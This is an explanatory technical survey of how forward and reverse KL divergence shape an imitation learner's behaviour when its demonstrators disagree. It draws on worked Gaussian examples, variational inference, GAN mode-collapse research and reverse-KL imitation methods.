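# Forward and reverse KL in imitation learning: does the imitator blend, mix or commit when its demonstrators disagree?

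## The question and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. The recordings are demonstrations, the people or programs that produced them are demonstrators, and the model trained on them is the imitator. Engineers use it when a good example is easier to supply than a rule or a score, as in steering a car or moving a robot arm. Supervised fine-tuning is a version of imitation learning in which a language model already trained on a large body of text is trained further on prompts paired with answers written by people or sometimes by a stronger model.

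Practical datasets pool data from many demonstrators, who don't all do the same thing, but much of the theory assumes a single demonstrator. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a paper on learning from people of mixed skill, finds this assumption in a large body of research, including the classic methods.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a road with an obstacle in it. Half the drivers in the data pass on the left and half on the right. An imitator trained on all of them might steer between the two, straight into the obstacle. This is *blending*, behaviour that lies between the demonstrators' and that none of them showed. The imitator might instead pass on the left every time. This is *committing*, which means copying one demonstrator, or one group, and dropping the rest. Or it might pass on the left in half its runs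 and on the right in the other half, which is *mixing*. The choice of side has to hold for a whole run, because an imitator that chose again at random every tenth of a second would weave its way into the obstacle. People often say that a model "hedges" when it gives weight to more than one demonstrator, but that word covers both mixing, which avoids the obstacle, and blending, which hits it.

The same three outcomes can occur in text. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half the people writing answers for a fine-tuning dataset argue for a recommendation, while the other half lay out the considerations and leave the decision to the reader. An imitator that commits recommends every time, while one that mixes recommends in half its conversations. One that blends might write an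 even-handed survey with half a recommendation at the end, which neither group would endorse.

Blending isn't always a failure in text, however. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes a kind of model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it may do by synthesizing them in a single response. If each demonstrator argued for only one view, that synthesis would be a blend, and quite possibly the best answer available.

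### What pooling keeps and what it loses

Write πᵢ for the distribution of demonstrator i's behaviour, that is, how probable each possible action or answer is when i is the one acting. Write wᵢ for the share of the data that came from i. The pooled data then follow the mixture

p = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ

and the imitator has a distribution of its own, q. On the road, p puts one half on the left and one half on the right. Each side is a *mode*, a separate region of high probability. Mixing at the demonstrators' own rates means q = p. Committing to demonstrator i means q = πᵢ. Blending means that q puts weight in the gap between modes, where p has next to none.

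Pooling discards the record of who made each choice. If half the drivers always go left and half always go right, p is the same as if every driver tossed a coin. Wu and Bodhwani, who write the same weighted sum for groups in a population, give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates gets both groups wrong but still matches the overall 50/50 split, so no comparison of q with p can detect the error.

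### Two directions of one measure

Training needs a number for how far q is from p. The usual candidates belong to one family, the *f-divergences*:

D_f(p‖q) = Σₓ q(x) f( p(x) / q(x) )

Here x runs over all possible behaviours and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the total is zero when the two distributions agree. Each choice of f gives a different measure. Setting f(u) = u log u gives forward KL (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler), and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL:

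forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

Forward KL averages over what the demonstrators did and is large when the imitator gives little probability to something they showed. Reverse KL averages over what the imitator does and is large when the imitator does something they rarely showed. Some papers, including Ke and colleagues', call minimising forward KL M-projection and minimising reverse KL I-projection.

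Suppose the imitator on the road goes left 90% of the time and right 10%. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. Reverse KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The table adds other imitators, including one that drives straight at the obstacle in a fifth of its runs.

| Left | Right | Straight ahead | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
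|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | infinite |

An imitator that always goes left has infinite forward KL because it gives half the demonstrations zero probability. Its reverse KL is log 2. More generally, when demonstrators don't overlap, committing to one with share w gives a reverse KL of log(1/w). With a 90/10 split, that is 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. An imitator that crashes one time in five shows the opposite pattern, with low forward KL and infinite reverse KL.

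Mixing at the true rates, shown in the top row, scores zero in both columns, so neither direction of KL favours committing or blending over it. The two directions favour different distributions only when the imitator can't represent that mixture. The set of distributions an imitator can represent is its *model class*. If the class contained only the bottom two rows of the table, minimising forward KL would select the car that sometimes crashes, and minimising reverse KL would select the car that always goes left.

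This is the basis of a common claim that the choice of divergence determines what an imitator does when its demonstrators disagree. *f-GAIL* (2020), a paper on imitation with a learnable divergence, gives the standard version, that forward KL suits learning several modes and reverse KL suits learning one. The two are usually called *mass-covering* and *mode-seeking*, respectively. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that researchers often recommend reverse KL for imitation because averaging over modes can be dangerous. An October 2026 tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, repeats the claim for language models and suggests mode-seeking for imitating some aspects of the demonstrations and discarding others.

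### Why ordinary training minimises forward KL

Most imitators never face a choice of divergence, because the simplest way to train one already fixes it. Split forward KL into two sums:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log p(x) − Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

The first sum is minus the *entropy* of p, a measure of how spread out the demonstrators' behaviour is. It depends only on the demonstrators, so training can't change it. Minimising forward KL therefore means maximising the second sum, which is the average log-probability that the imitator gives to demonstrated behaviour. The dataset is a sample from p, so an average over the dataset estimates this sum. Maximum likelihood maximises that average, so it is forward KL minimisation with the constant left out.

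*Behavioural cloning*, the supervised learning of actions from demonstrations, minimises forward KL one step at a time. Ke and colleagues show that this also minimises forward KL over whole routes. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of the driver's choices and of the world's responses to them. The response probabilities for a given action are the same whoever takes it, so they cancel in the ratio p/q, and the logarithm of what remains is a sum over individual actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the word fragments from which it builds an answer. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the fine-tuning loss as forward KL over complete answers in the same way. Liu points out in the course notes *Imitation Learning* that minimising squared error on a steering angle is also maximum likelihood, for a bell curve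 of fixed width, which is why it averages left and right into straight ahead.

Reverse KL is harder to use because it averages over the imitator's own behaviour. Training has to generate new behaviour as it goes, and for each behaviour x it needs p(x), the probability that the demonstrators would have done the same, which a dataset doesn't contain. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) conclude in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning can't use reverse KL, since only samples are available. Distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model's output distribution, can use it because the teacher's probabilities can be computed.

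With human demonstrators there are indirect routes. One is to train a second model, a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the imitator's output. A perfect discriminator assigns x the probability D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) of being a demonstration, and then log( D / (1 − D) ) equals log(p/q), the missing quantity with its sign reversed. Sun proposes this for language models. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) sets out the general version, which covers every f-divergence:

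D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p( T(x) ) − E_q( f*(T(x)) )

E_p is the average over demonstrations, E_q is the average over the imitator's output, f* is a companion function computed from f, and T is a scoring function that training adjusts to increase the right-hand side. Both averages can be estimated from samples alone. But the imitator then minimises a lower bound on the divergence, which may be a poor estimate of it. Ke and colleagues concede that for reverse KL the ideal scoring function can be unbounded and may take exponentially many samples to learn, and they call forward KL the only divergence they can measure.

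The other option is to query a demonstrator. Reverse KL over whole routes decomposes exactly into comparisons of actions in the situations the imitator reaches, so someone can ask the demonstrator what to do in those situations. The demonstrator normally replies with an action rather than a probability, so some estimation is still needed. The demonstrators must also be available during training, which is awkward if there were several hundred of them.

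### Why demonstrators disagree

Nothing in either formula depends on the reason for a disagreement, but whether an outcome is acceptable often does. Three reasons need separating.

Some disagreement is *error*. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and a literature review, defines error as a failure to follow the instructions and proposes retraining annotators, giving them feedback or filtering them out. Disagreement caused by carelessness, lack of skill or a clumsy interface also counts as error. Error need not be random. *Imitating the Imperfect* treats structured mistakes, which a demonstrator makes repeatedly, as a separate difficulty for imitation methods. An imitator that mixes faithfully will reproduce such mistakes as often as people made them.

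Demonstrators can also disagree by choosing between *equally good alternatives*. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) describe two people controlling a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. One moves the arm across the table and then down to the nut, while the other moves it down and then across. People tend to pick a route without noticing. Neither route is better, so an imitator that commits to one loses nothing the task requires. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish this kind of disagreement from suboptimality, where demonstrations are poor by some objective reward.

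The last kind of disagreement comes from *differing values*. *Data Annotation as Measurement* classifies these cases as subjectivity, where a judgement depends on the annotator's own values, feelings or beliefs. Disagreement over car-free streets is an example. If the imitator commits here, one side's view disappears from its answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, offer some evidence of how much disagreement over text comes from error. In two datasets where several annotators compared the same pairs of model answers, they found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then sorted examples by cause, allowing more than one cause each. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend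 to be a database server; one answer described the server and the other acted as one, and both are fair readings. The samples were small, the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, and the annotators were judging answers, not writing them. Still, error seems to account for the smaller share. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, interpret the same study as attributing fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure annotation error, though they acknowledge that error is still hard to tell from legitimate variation in practice.

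It is hard to tell why demonstrators disagree because the pooled data look the same whatever the reason. Suppose one answer in ten is a refusal to help design a video game about overthrowing a government. The writer may have misread the guidelines, thought a refusal was as good as an answer, or objected on principle. In all three cases, refusal has a probability of one tenth under p, the distribution of the pooled answers.

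### Four positions

Ke and colleagues argue for committing, because in many tasks any one demonstrator's way is good enough, so the imitator should settle on a real one, and reverse KL will make it do so. Those who favour covering would keep maximum likelihood and improve the model or the data instead, based on results such as those in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), where more fine-tuning data moved a model's diversity towards that of its target. A third option is to record who demonstrated what, since a model that keeps track of the source can learn each πᵢ separately, as do many of the annotator models that Xu and Jurgens survey in *Beyond Consensus* (2026). A fourth view is that the choice of divergence is secondary. Both directions of KL have the same optimum and nearly the same gradients close to it, as Zucchet and Linderman restate, so on this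 view the outcome depends mainly on how far the imitator falls short of p.

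## What each direction does to a model that cannot fit everyone

All four positions accept the same mathematics for a model that is too simple for its data. Most of it comes from two fields outside imitation learning. Variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one, supplied the theory, and generative modelling, which trains models to produce things such as images, supplied most of the experiments. Both fields teach it with the same example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Zucchet and Linderman call this example canonical but an imperfect proxy for language models, and study a small softmax model instead. The bell curve is still the easiest example to start with, because a reader can check the numbers with a calculator.

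### One bell curve for two groups of drivers

Put the obstacle from the road example at position 0 and let it reach one metre to each side. In 70% of the data the drivers pass about three metres to the left, and in the other 30% they pass about three metres to the right. Within each group, positions vary with a standard deviation of one metre. Writing N(m, v) for a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean m and variance v, the pooled data follow

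p = 0.7 N(−3, 1) + 0.3 N(3, 1)

The imitator's model class contains only single Gaussians, so training can adjust a mean μ and a variance σ² and nothing else.

Minimising forward KL means maximising the average of log q(x) over the demonstrations. For a Gaussian,

log q(x) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

and the average is highest when μ and σ² equal the mean and variance of the data. The mean is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2. Both groups have a mean square of 1 + 9 = 10, so the variance is 10 − 1.2² = 8.56. This is *moment matching*, and the result is a blend. About 25% of the imitator's runs end between −1 and 1, where the obstacle is. The drivers end up there about 2% of the time. The imitator's single most likely position is −1.2, which is 20 centimetres from the obstacle's edge.

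Reverse KL has no such formula, but we can approximate it. Around the left-hand group, p is almost exactly 0.7 N(−3, 1), because the other group is six standard deviations away. If q is N(−3, 1), the ratio q/p is about 1/0.7 wherever q has significant weight, so reverse KL is about −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats. The same reasoning for the right-hand group gives −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats. Each of these Gaussians is very close to a local optimum, where any small change increases reverse KL.

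| Imitator | Mean | Variance | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends | −1.2 | 8.56 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Commits to the 70% | −3 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Commits to the 30% | 3 | 1 | 12.0 | 1.2 |

In the reverse KL column, committing to the larger group gives the lowest value, as the usual account predicts, but committing to the smaller group gives a higher value than blending. So reverse KL doesn't always favour a behaviour that some demonstrators showed over one that none did.

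These results depend on the model class. If the class also contained mixtures of two Gaussians, it would contain p, and minimizing either KL would again recover p. The imitator would still mix, rather than blend or commit, if it could place two Gaussians but had to use them equally often. With one Gaussian on each group, forward KL is 0.08 and reverse KL is 0.09, both far below any value in the table, so minimizing either one gives a 50/50 mixture instead of 70/30.

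### What committing costs

This −ln w rule is the same as the log(1/w) given earlier for demonstrators who don't overlap. Overlap can only lower the reverse KL of copying demonstrator i, because p is never smaller than wᵢπᵢ, that demonstrator's contribution to p.

The rule takes into account how much of the data a demonstrator supplied, but not how good the demonstrator is. Copying an expert who supplied 1% of the data gives a reverse KL of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for copying the novices who supplied the other 99%. Anyone who wants the imitator to commit to the best demonstrator therefore needs some other signal. If an imitator copies several non-overlapping demonstrators at their correct relative rates, its reverse KL is −ln of their combined share. Adding another demonstrator always lowers this value, so minimizing reverse KL favors copying three demonstrators over one when the imitator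 can represent all three.

A group's consistency doesn't affect whether the imitator commits to it, provided the model class can represent the group's behaviour. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow peak and a short, wide one. When the fit covered only one peak, it covered the one with more total probability, not the taller one. Applied to demonstrations, this means that an imitator that commits to one group copies the majority, even if the minority is more consistent.

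These results describe the best solution, which training may not find. An imitator that has settled on N(3, 1) passes to the left of the obstacle's centre about once in 740 runs, so a training signal averaged over its own runs contains almost no information about the larger group, which passes on the left. Where the imitator ends up depends largely on where it started. If the groups are evenly split, as in the original road example, and still six metres apart, reverse KL has a third local optimum, a wide Gaussian centred on the obstacle with a variance of about 7.6. This Gaussian hits the obstacle in 28% of its runs. Its reverse KL is 0.84, against 0.69 for committing to either side, but no small adjustment improves on it. An optimiser that starts from a wide distribution can therefore end in a blend even while minimising reverse KL, which is supposed to prevent blending.

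The two directions give clearly different results only when the groups are well separated. If the two groups of drivers are moved to −1 and 1, with the same 70/30 split and the same spread but no obstacle, their behaviour merges into a single hump. Forward KL then gives a mean of −0.40 and a variance of 1.84, and reverse KL gives a mean of about −0.39 and a variance of about 1.77. Reverse KL has only one optimum here, and it lies between the groups. So if one driver leaves slightly more room at the kerb than another, reverse KL makes the imitator average them, much as forward KL does, instead of copying one of them. This is probably harmless, since the drivers themselves often use the positions in between.

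### Other divergences

Forward and reverse KL are two points on a continuous scale. Minka used a family called *alpha-divergences*, which for ordinary probability distributions is

D_α(p‖q) = ( 1 − Σₓ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

Conventions for α vary. In the one used here, reverse KL is the limit as α approaches 0 and forward KL the limit as α approaches 1. Setting α = ½ gives the Hellinger distance, which is symmetric in p and q.

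When α is 0 or less, the divergence is *zero-forcing*: wherever p is zero, q has to be zero too, or the total is infinite. When α is 1 or more, it is *zero-avoiding*, which means that q can't be zero anywhere that p is positive. Minka calls divergences of this kind inclusive. Between 0 and 1 neither rule holds, and both kinds of mistake have a finite price. For demonstrators who don't overlap, the formula gives the price of committing to one with share w as

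(1 − w^α) / ( α(1 − α) )

If a model imitates only the 70% group, its α-divergence from the demonstrators is 0.36 at α = 0 (reverse KL), 0.65 at α = ½ and about 3 at α = 0.9. It becomes infinite at α = 1, which is forward KL, so a model trained with forward KL cannot drop any demonstrator.

Another of Minka's examples applies the same α scale to two yes-or-no variables instead of bell curves. The variables always agree, both being "no" a quarter of the time and "yes" otherwise, but the model has to treat them as independent. Suppose, for example, that a quarter of writers use British spelling for two words and the rest use American spelling for both, while the imitator picks each spelling separately. Under forward KL, the imitator uses British spelling for each word a quarter of the time, as the writers do, but it mixes the two spellings in three answers out of eight, which no writer did.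 At α = ¾, it uses British spelling 16% of the time and mixes the spellings in 27% of answers. At α = ½ and below, it always writes American. The divergence at α = ½ is the symmetric Hellinger distance, so the imitator commits even though the demonstrators are split and the divergence favours neither direction. A real language model doesn't have this restriction, because it chooses each word based on the ones before it.

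When demonstrators form a continuum, minimising reverse KL makes the imitator spread out along it rather than pick one point. Large groups may well form such a continuum, from cautious to bold or from terse to wordy. Suppose p consists of 100 identical Gaussians in a row, spaced one standard deviation apart so that they form a plateau. A single Gaussian as wide as one component has a reverse KL of about 3.2, while one fifteen times as wide has a reverse KL of about 0.5. Minka says that, for such a plateau, the best single Gaussian under a zero-forcing divergence is only as wide as one component. That is wrong for reverse KL but right for strongly negative α. At α = −1, for instance, any Gaussian with more than twice one component's variance has infinite divergence.

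The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is another member of the f-divergence family and matters because of its role in image generation. It compares both distributions with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Since m is never less than half of p or half of q, the total can't exceed log 2. Each unit of demonstrated probability that the imitator drops completely adds ½ log 2 to the total, and so does each unit of probability it assigns to behaviour nobody demonstrated.

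Researchers disagree about whether Jensen–Shannon divergence is mode-seeking. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) classifies it as neither mode-seeking nor covering, because it penalizes both kinds of large error only lightly. *Uni-Instruct* (2025) uses only the limit of f(r)/r as r grows, where r is the data's probability divided by the model's. This limit is the penalty for dropping something, and a divergence counts as mode-seeking if it is finite, as it is for both Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL. The 2020 test is more informative for imitation because it separates the penalty for dropping a demonstrator from the penalty for inventing a behaviour.

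### What variational inference found

Unlike someone with a folder of demonstrations, statisticians who do variational inference have no samples from p, but they do have a formula for it, at least up to a constant. Reverse KL needs only the formula, so it became their default. Their usual simple model is *mean-field*, which treats all the variables as independent.

Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* used a two-variable Gaussian to illustrate that this combination produces a q more compact than p. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved it for Gaussians with any number of variables. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances of p, the reverse KL solution gives variable i the variance

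1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ ≤ Σᵢᵢ

With two variables whose correlation is ρ, reverse KL gives each one a variance 1 − ρ² times its true variance. At a correlation of 0.9, that is only 19% of the true variance. This example has one mode and no disagreement between demonstrators, but reverse KL still understates the spread because a wide q that ignores the correlation would put weight where p has little. An imitator trained this way could therefore vary less than its demonstrator, even when there is only one. Forward KL recovers each variance exactly but overstates the variables' joint spread.

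The shrinkage is smaller by some measures. When every pair of variables has the same correlation ε, adding more variables brings each fitted variance down towards 1 − ε of its true value, but the shortfall in entropy per variable shrinks to zero. Margossian and Saul also tried targets that weren't Gaussian. On a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, the fit collapsed onto one of them, as in the driving example. On five models from applied statistics, it understated the variances on average, though not for every variable. They also cite a 2011 result by Turner and Sahani that the same method *over*estimates entropy for a mixture of largely overlapping Gaussians. Reverse KL therefore has a strong tendency to understate spread, but it doesn't always do so.

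Minka advised choosing a divergence according to its use. If the family of models fits well, the choice hardly matters. If it fits badly, a divergence that settles on one mode is safer. In between, the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, Minka fitted single Gaussians to random two-Gaussian mixtures and compared how much probability each fit put above zero with the true amount. Forward KL did best, and the divergences below α = 1 did worse because they tended to put all the probability on one side. Estimating how many people hold a view is this kind of problem. Settling on one mode is better when the modes are mirror images of each other, as happens when a statistical model's components can swap labels without changing any prediction. One copy is then enough, and covering them all wastes the model's capacity. The two routes to the nut and peg are close to this case.

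### Does the divergence explain dropped modes?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) let researchers test these ideas on models much more flexible than a bell curve. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images and is trained to make a discriminator classify them as real. In theory, the original procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The images were sharp but often came in only a few varieties, a failure known as *mode collapse*, which people commonly blamed on the divergence.

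Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) showed in *f-GAN* that any f-divergence can train a generator, which made it possible to compare their effects. Their method uses the same sampled lower bound that imitation learning later borrowed. They first fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture. Its standard deviation was 1.83 under forward KL, 1.75 under Jensen–Shannon and 1.63 under reverse KL, which is the expected order, though the gaps are modest. They then trained image generators on 168,103 photographs of classrooms, and forward KL, squared Hellinger distance and the original GAN objective produced equally realistic pictures. Their explanation was that the choice of divergence changes the learned distribution only when the generator isn't rich enough to match the data.

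Goodfellow, who had led the work that introduced GANs, argued in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the choice of divergence doesn't explain mode collapse. He pointed out that f-GANs trained on forward KL still produced sharp images of only a few kinds, though forward KL should have made them cover every kind. He also noted that GANs often produce fewer modes than they have the capacity for. Reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can hold, as the group version of the −ln w rule implies, so a generator that has room for a hundred modes but produces five isn't minimising reverse KL or anything like it.

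The tutorial attributes the problem to the training procedure. If training found the best discriminator for every candidate generator and then picked the best generator, that generator would reproduce the data. In the reverse order, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to put every output on the single point that the discriminator scores as most real. Actual training alternates small steps for both networks, and nothing guarantees that it behaves like the first order. In a toy run by Metz and colleagues, which the tutorial reproduces, the generator makes one mode at a time and moves on whenever the discriminator learns to reject it. The generator dropped noticeably fewer modes when they let it take account of the discriminator's next few learning steps, ten or fewer.

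Later work casts doubt on the evidence from forward KL. Almost everyone trains the generator with an altered loss, called non-saturating, that gives it a stronger signal early on. Shannon and colleagues proved that this loss changes which divergence the training minimises. With it, the standard GAN approximately minimises KL(½p + ½q‖p), a softened reverse KL that is strongly mode-seeking, and forward KL becomes exactly reverse KL. Nowozin and colleagues had reported finding the altered loss useful for other divergences too, so the "forward KL" networks in Goodfellow's argument may have been minimising reverse KL. The argument from unused capacity still holds, since it doesn't depend on which divergence the networks were minimising.

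A cleaner test varies only the generator's divergence. Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Every run used the same architecture, settings and discriminator objective, and only the generator's α changed. At α = −3 and α = −1, the samples missed much of the variety in the data and had too many greens and browns. At α = ½ and under forward KL, the colours and classes were much more varied and the images looked no worse. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that they judged all this by eye. *Cumulant GAN* (2020) reports a similar contrast on a ring of eight Gaussians. Training on forward KL tended to cover all eight, while training on reverse KL tended to select some of them and still hadn't fully covered the ring after 10,000 iterations. So the divergence does affect how many modes a GAN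 keeps, contrary to the strongest version of Goodfellow's claim.

More recent evidence comes from diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps. Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025), in *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, trained students to reproduce such a teacher's images in one step. They showed that changing the divergence only changes a weight in the student's update. The update averages, over images x that the student has generated, a correction towards the teacher multiplied by

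h(r) = r² f″(r), where r = p(x)/q(x)

Here p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and r = p/q. The weight is always 1 for reverse KL. For forward KL it is r, so images that the student makes too rarely count for more, and for Jensen–Shannon it is r/(r + 1), which never exceeds 1. The less mode-seeking divergences beat the previous best reverse KL methods, but the most mode-covering ones weren't always best. They generally did best on CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet-64 and on text-to-image generation, the divergences with less noisy updates did best, and Jensen–Shannon set the record for one-step generation. *Uni-Instruct* also found better scores with forward KL than with mode-seeking alternatives. The scores in both papers measure realism as well as variety, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the student dropped modes.

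Other work supports Goodfellow's emphasis on training. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that a discriminator designed to distinguish a particular family of generators well can, in principle, reduce mode collapse. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) calls the way collapse happens in practice a mystery and constructs two toy cases. The collapse comes from a kink in the discriminator in one case and, in the other, from numerical error that builds up because the training steps are too large. Shannon and colleagues compared the discriminator's scores on real and generated faces for StyleGAN, a strong face generator from 2019 trained with a version of the non-saturating loss. They saw no substantial mode-seeking, despite the divergence StyleGAN was minimising.

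Both explanations seem to be partly right. The divergence pushes a GAN towards more or fewer modes, and unstable training can remove many more. The instability explanation doesn't carry over to ordinary imitation learning. A GAN's generator learns only from outputs it has produced, so if it never makes a certain kind of image, no weight, however large, can bring that kind back. This is why forward KL guarantees less in a GAN than it does in theory. In behavioural cloning and supervised fine-tuning, every demonstrator's data enters the training signal at its full share, even if the imitator never behaves that way. An imitator trained against a discriminator lacks this protection and can lose demonstrators for reasons unrelated to the divergence.

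## The case for committing to one demonstrator

Ke and colleagues argue that an imitator should commit to one demonstrator whenever copying any one of them would be good enough. They assume the imitator can't match the pooled data and must make some kind of error, so they ask which kind is safest. When some drivers go left and others go right, blending their actions risks a crash. An imitator that always goes left does something the demonstrators did many times without crashing, and anyone who has watched them knows what to expect. Committing may also be quicker. Ke and colleagues expect that learning every mode separately, as the earlier method InfoGAIL tries to do, would be prohibitively slow when there are several modes.

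A recent surgical robot experiment gives some support for committing. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations of two ways to grasp tissue. A model trained by regression averaged the two and never succeeded, while another model collapsed to one of them during training and succeeded 85% of the time. The second model wasn't trained with reverse KL, so the result supports committing but not any particular way of achieving it. In two of their simulated navigation tasks, each with sixteen valid routes, models that covered nearly every route succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs. Much of this failure probably occurred because models that change smoothly from one route to the next tend to produce invalid paths in between.

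Committing has a drawback even when every route is equally good. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in several different positions, and Datres and colleagues note that restricting it to one removes alternatives it may need when an obstacle or joint limit gets in the way. Likewise, a car that has only learned to pass on the left has no learned alternative if the left is blocked.

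### Existing methods as divergences

Ke and colleagues argue that existing methods minimise the wrong divergence. Behavioural cloning minimises forward KL. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains the imitator to fool a discriminator, as in a GAN. Apart from an entropy bonus, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, the imitator acts, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, and the imitator is retrained on the dataset with those answers added.

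Ke and colleagues connect DAgger with *total variation*, which is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all behaviours and never exceeds 1. Let K be the average forward KL between the demonstrator's choice of action and the imitator's, in the situations the imitator reaches, and let T be the number of steps in a run. Then

TV(p, q) ≤ T √K

DAgger's training reduces K, so it minimises total variation only indirectly. This connection helps explain a known failure, in which the imitator leaves a racetrack immediately and then copies the demonstrator perfectly in every situation it meets off the track. Its average error is small, and the total variation penalty can't exceed 1. Reverse KL would penalise it heavily for going where the demonstrator never went.

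An established method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), already minimised reverse KL. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward that would explain the demonstrations and trains the imitator to earn it. AIRL's reward is log D − log(1 − D), the discriminator-based estimate of log(p/q) described earlier. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* shows that training on this reward amounts to minimising reverse KL.

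The objective used in practice often differs from the stated one. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) gives the typical objective of imitation learning as reverse KL between the distributions of situations that the robot and the expert visit. It then turns to the most common method, behavioural cloning, which uses forward KL.

### How to train on reverse KL

Ke and colleagues' own method uses the sampled lower bound described earlier. For reverse KL, the bound can be written as

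KL(q‖p) ≥ E_q( V(x) ) − E_p( exp V(x) ) + 1

where x is a situation together with the action taken in it, and V is a score that a neural network assigns to x. The two sides are equal when V = log(q/p), so an ideal score is high for whatever the imitator does more often than the demonstrators.

Training repeats three steps. The imitator acts for a while to produce a sample from q. The scoring network then changes V to increase the right-hand side, using that sample and the demonstrations. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the imitator to lower its average V, which steers it away from things the demonstrators rarely did.

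Comparing situation–action pairs is a compromise. Ke and colleagues care about the divergence between whole routes, but estimating it would take far too much data because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. The divergence between pairs is never larger than the divergence between routes and can be much smaller. For example, suppose two drivers' routes cross halfway. An imitator that chooses at random at the crossing can produce every pair at the correct rate and still start on one driver's route and finish on the other's, which neither driver did.

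The exponential term causes the sampling problem that Ke and colleagues concede. If the imitator often does something that has a probability of e⁻¹⁰ under p, it would take about 22,000 demonstrations to expect one example of it. With fewer, the data can't distinguish very rare behaviour from behaviour that never occurs. The method also minimises only a lower bound, the drawback mentioned earlier.

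*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* partly addresses this last worry. It derives an *upper* bound on reverse KL and shows that AIRL can be seen as minimising it, so each round of training brings a real improvement if the discriminator is ideal. In practice, though, discriminators are least reliable in situations that the imitator or the expert never visits.

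If the demonstrator is available during training, Ke and colleagues can also prove an upper bound on the final reverse KL. The proof assumes that the demonstrator has at least some probability c of taking any action in any situation, and the bound grows in proportion to 1/c. A driver who would never steer into the obstacle has c = 0, so the guarantee fails in the kind of case that motivated the method.

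### The bandit and the grid

Ke and colleagues' simplest experiment is a *bandit*, a task with one situation and a single choice. The demonstrator picks action a half the time and b half the time, and never picks c. The imitator has three possible policies, or rules for choosing. Policy A always picks a, and policy B always picks b. Policy M picks a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. Ke and colleagues call ε control noise and set it to 0.28, so M picks c in 44% of cases. With so few policies, they could calculate every divergence exactly instead of estimating it. From the definitions, the values are:

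| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | infinite | 0.69 | 0.216 |
| M | 0.58 | infinite | 0.184 |

Minimising reverse KL selects A or B, which commits. Minimising either of the others selects M, which often does something that nobody showed.

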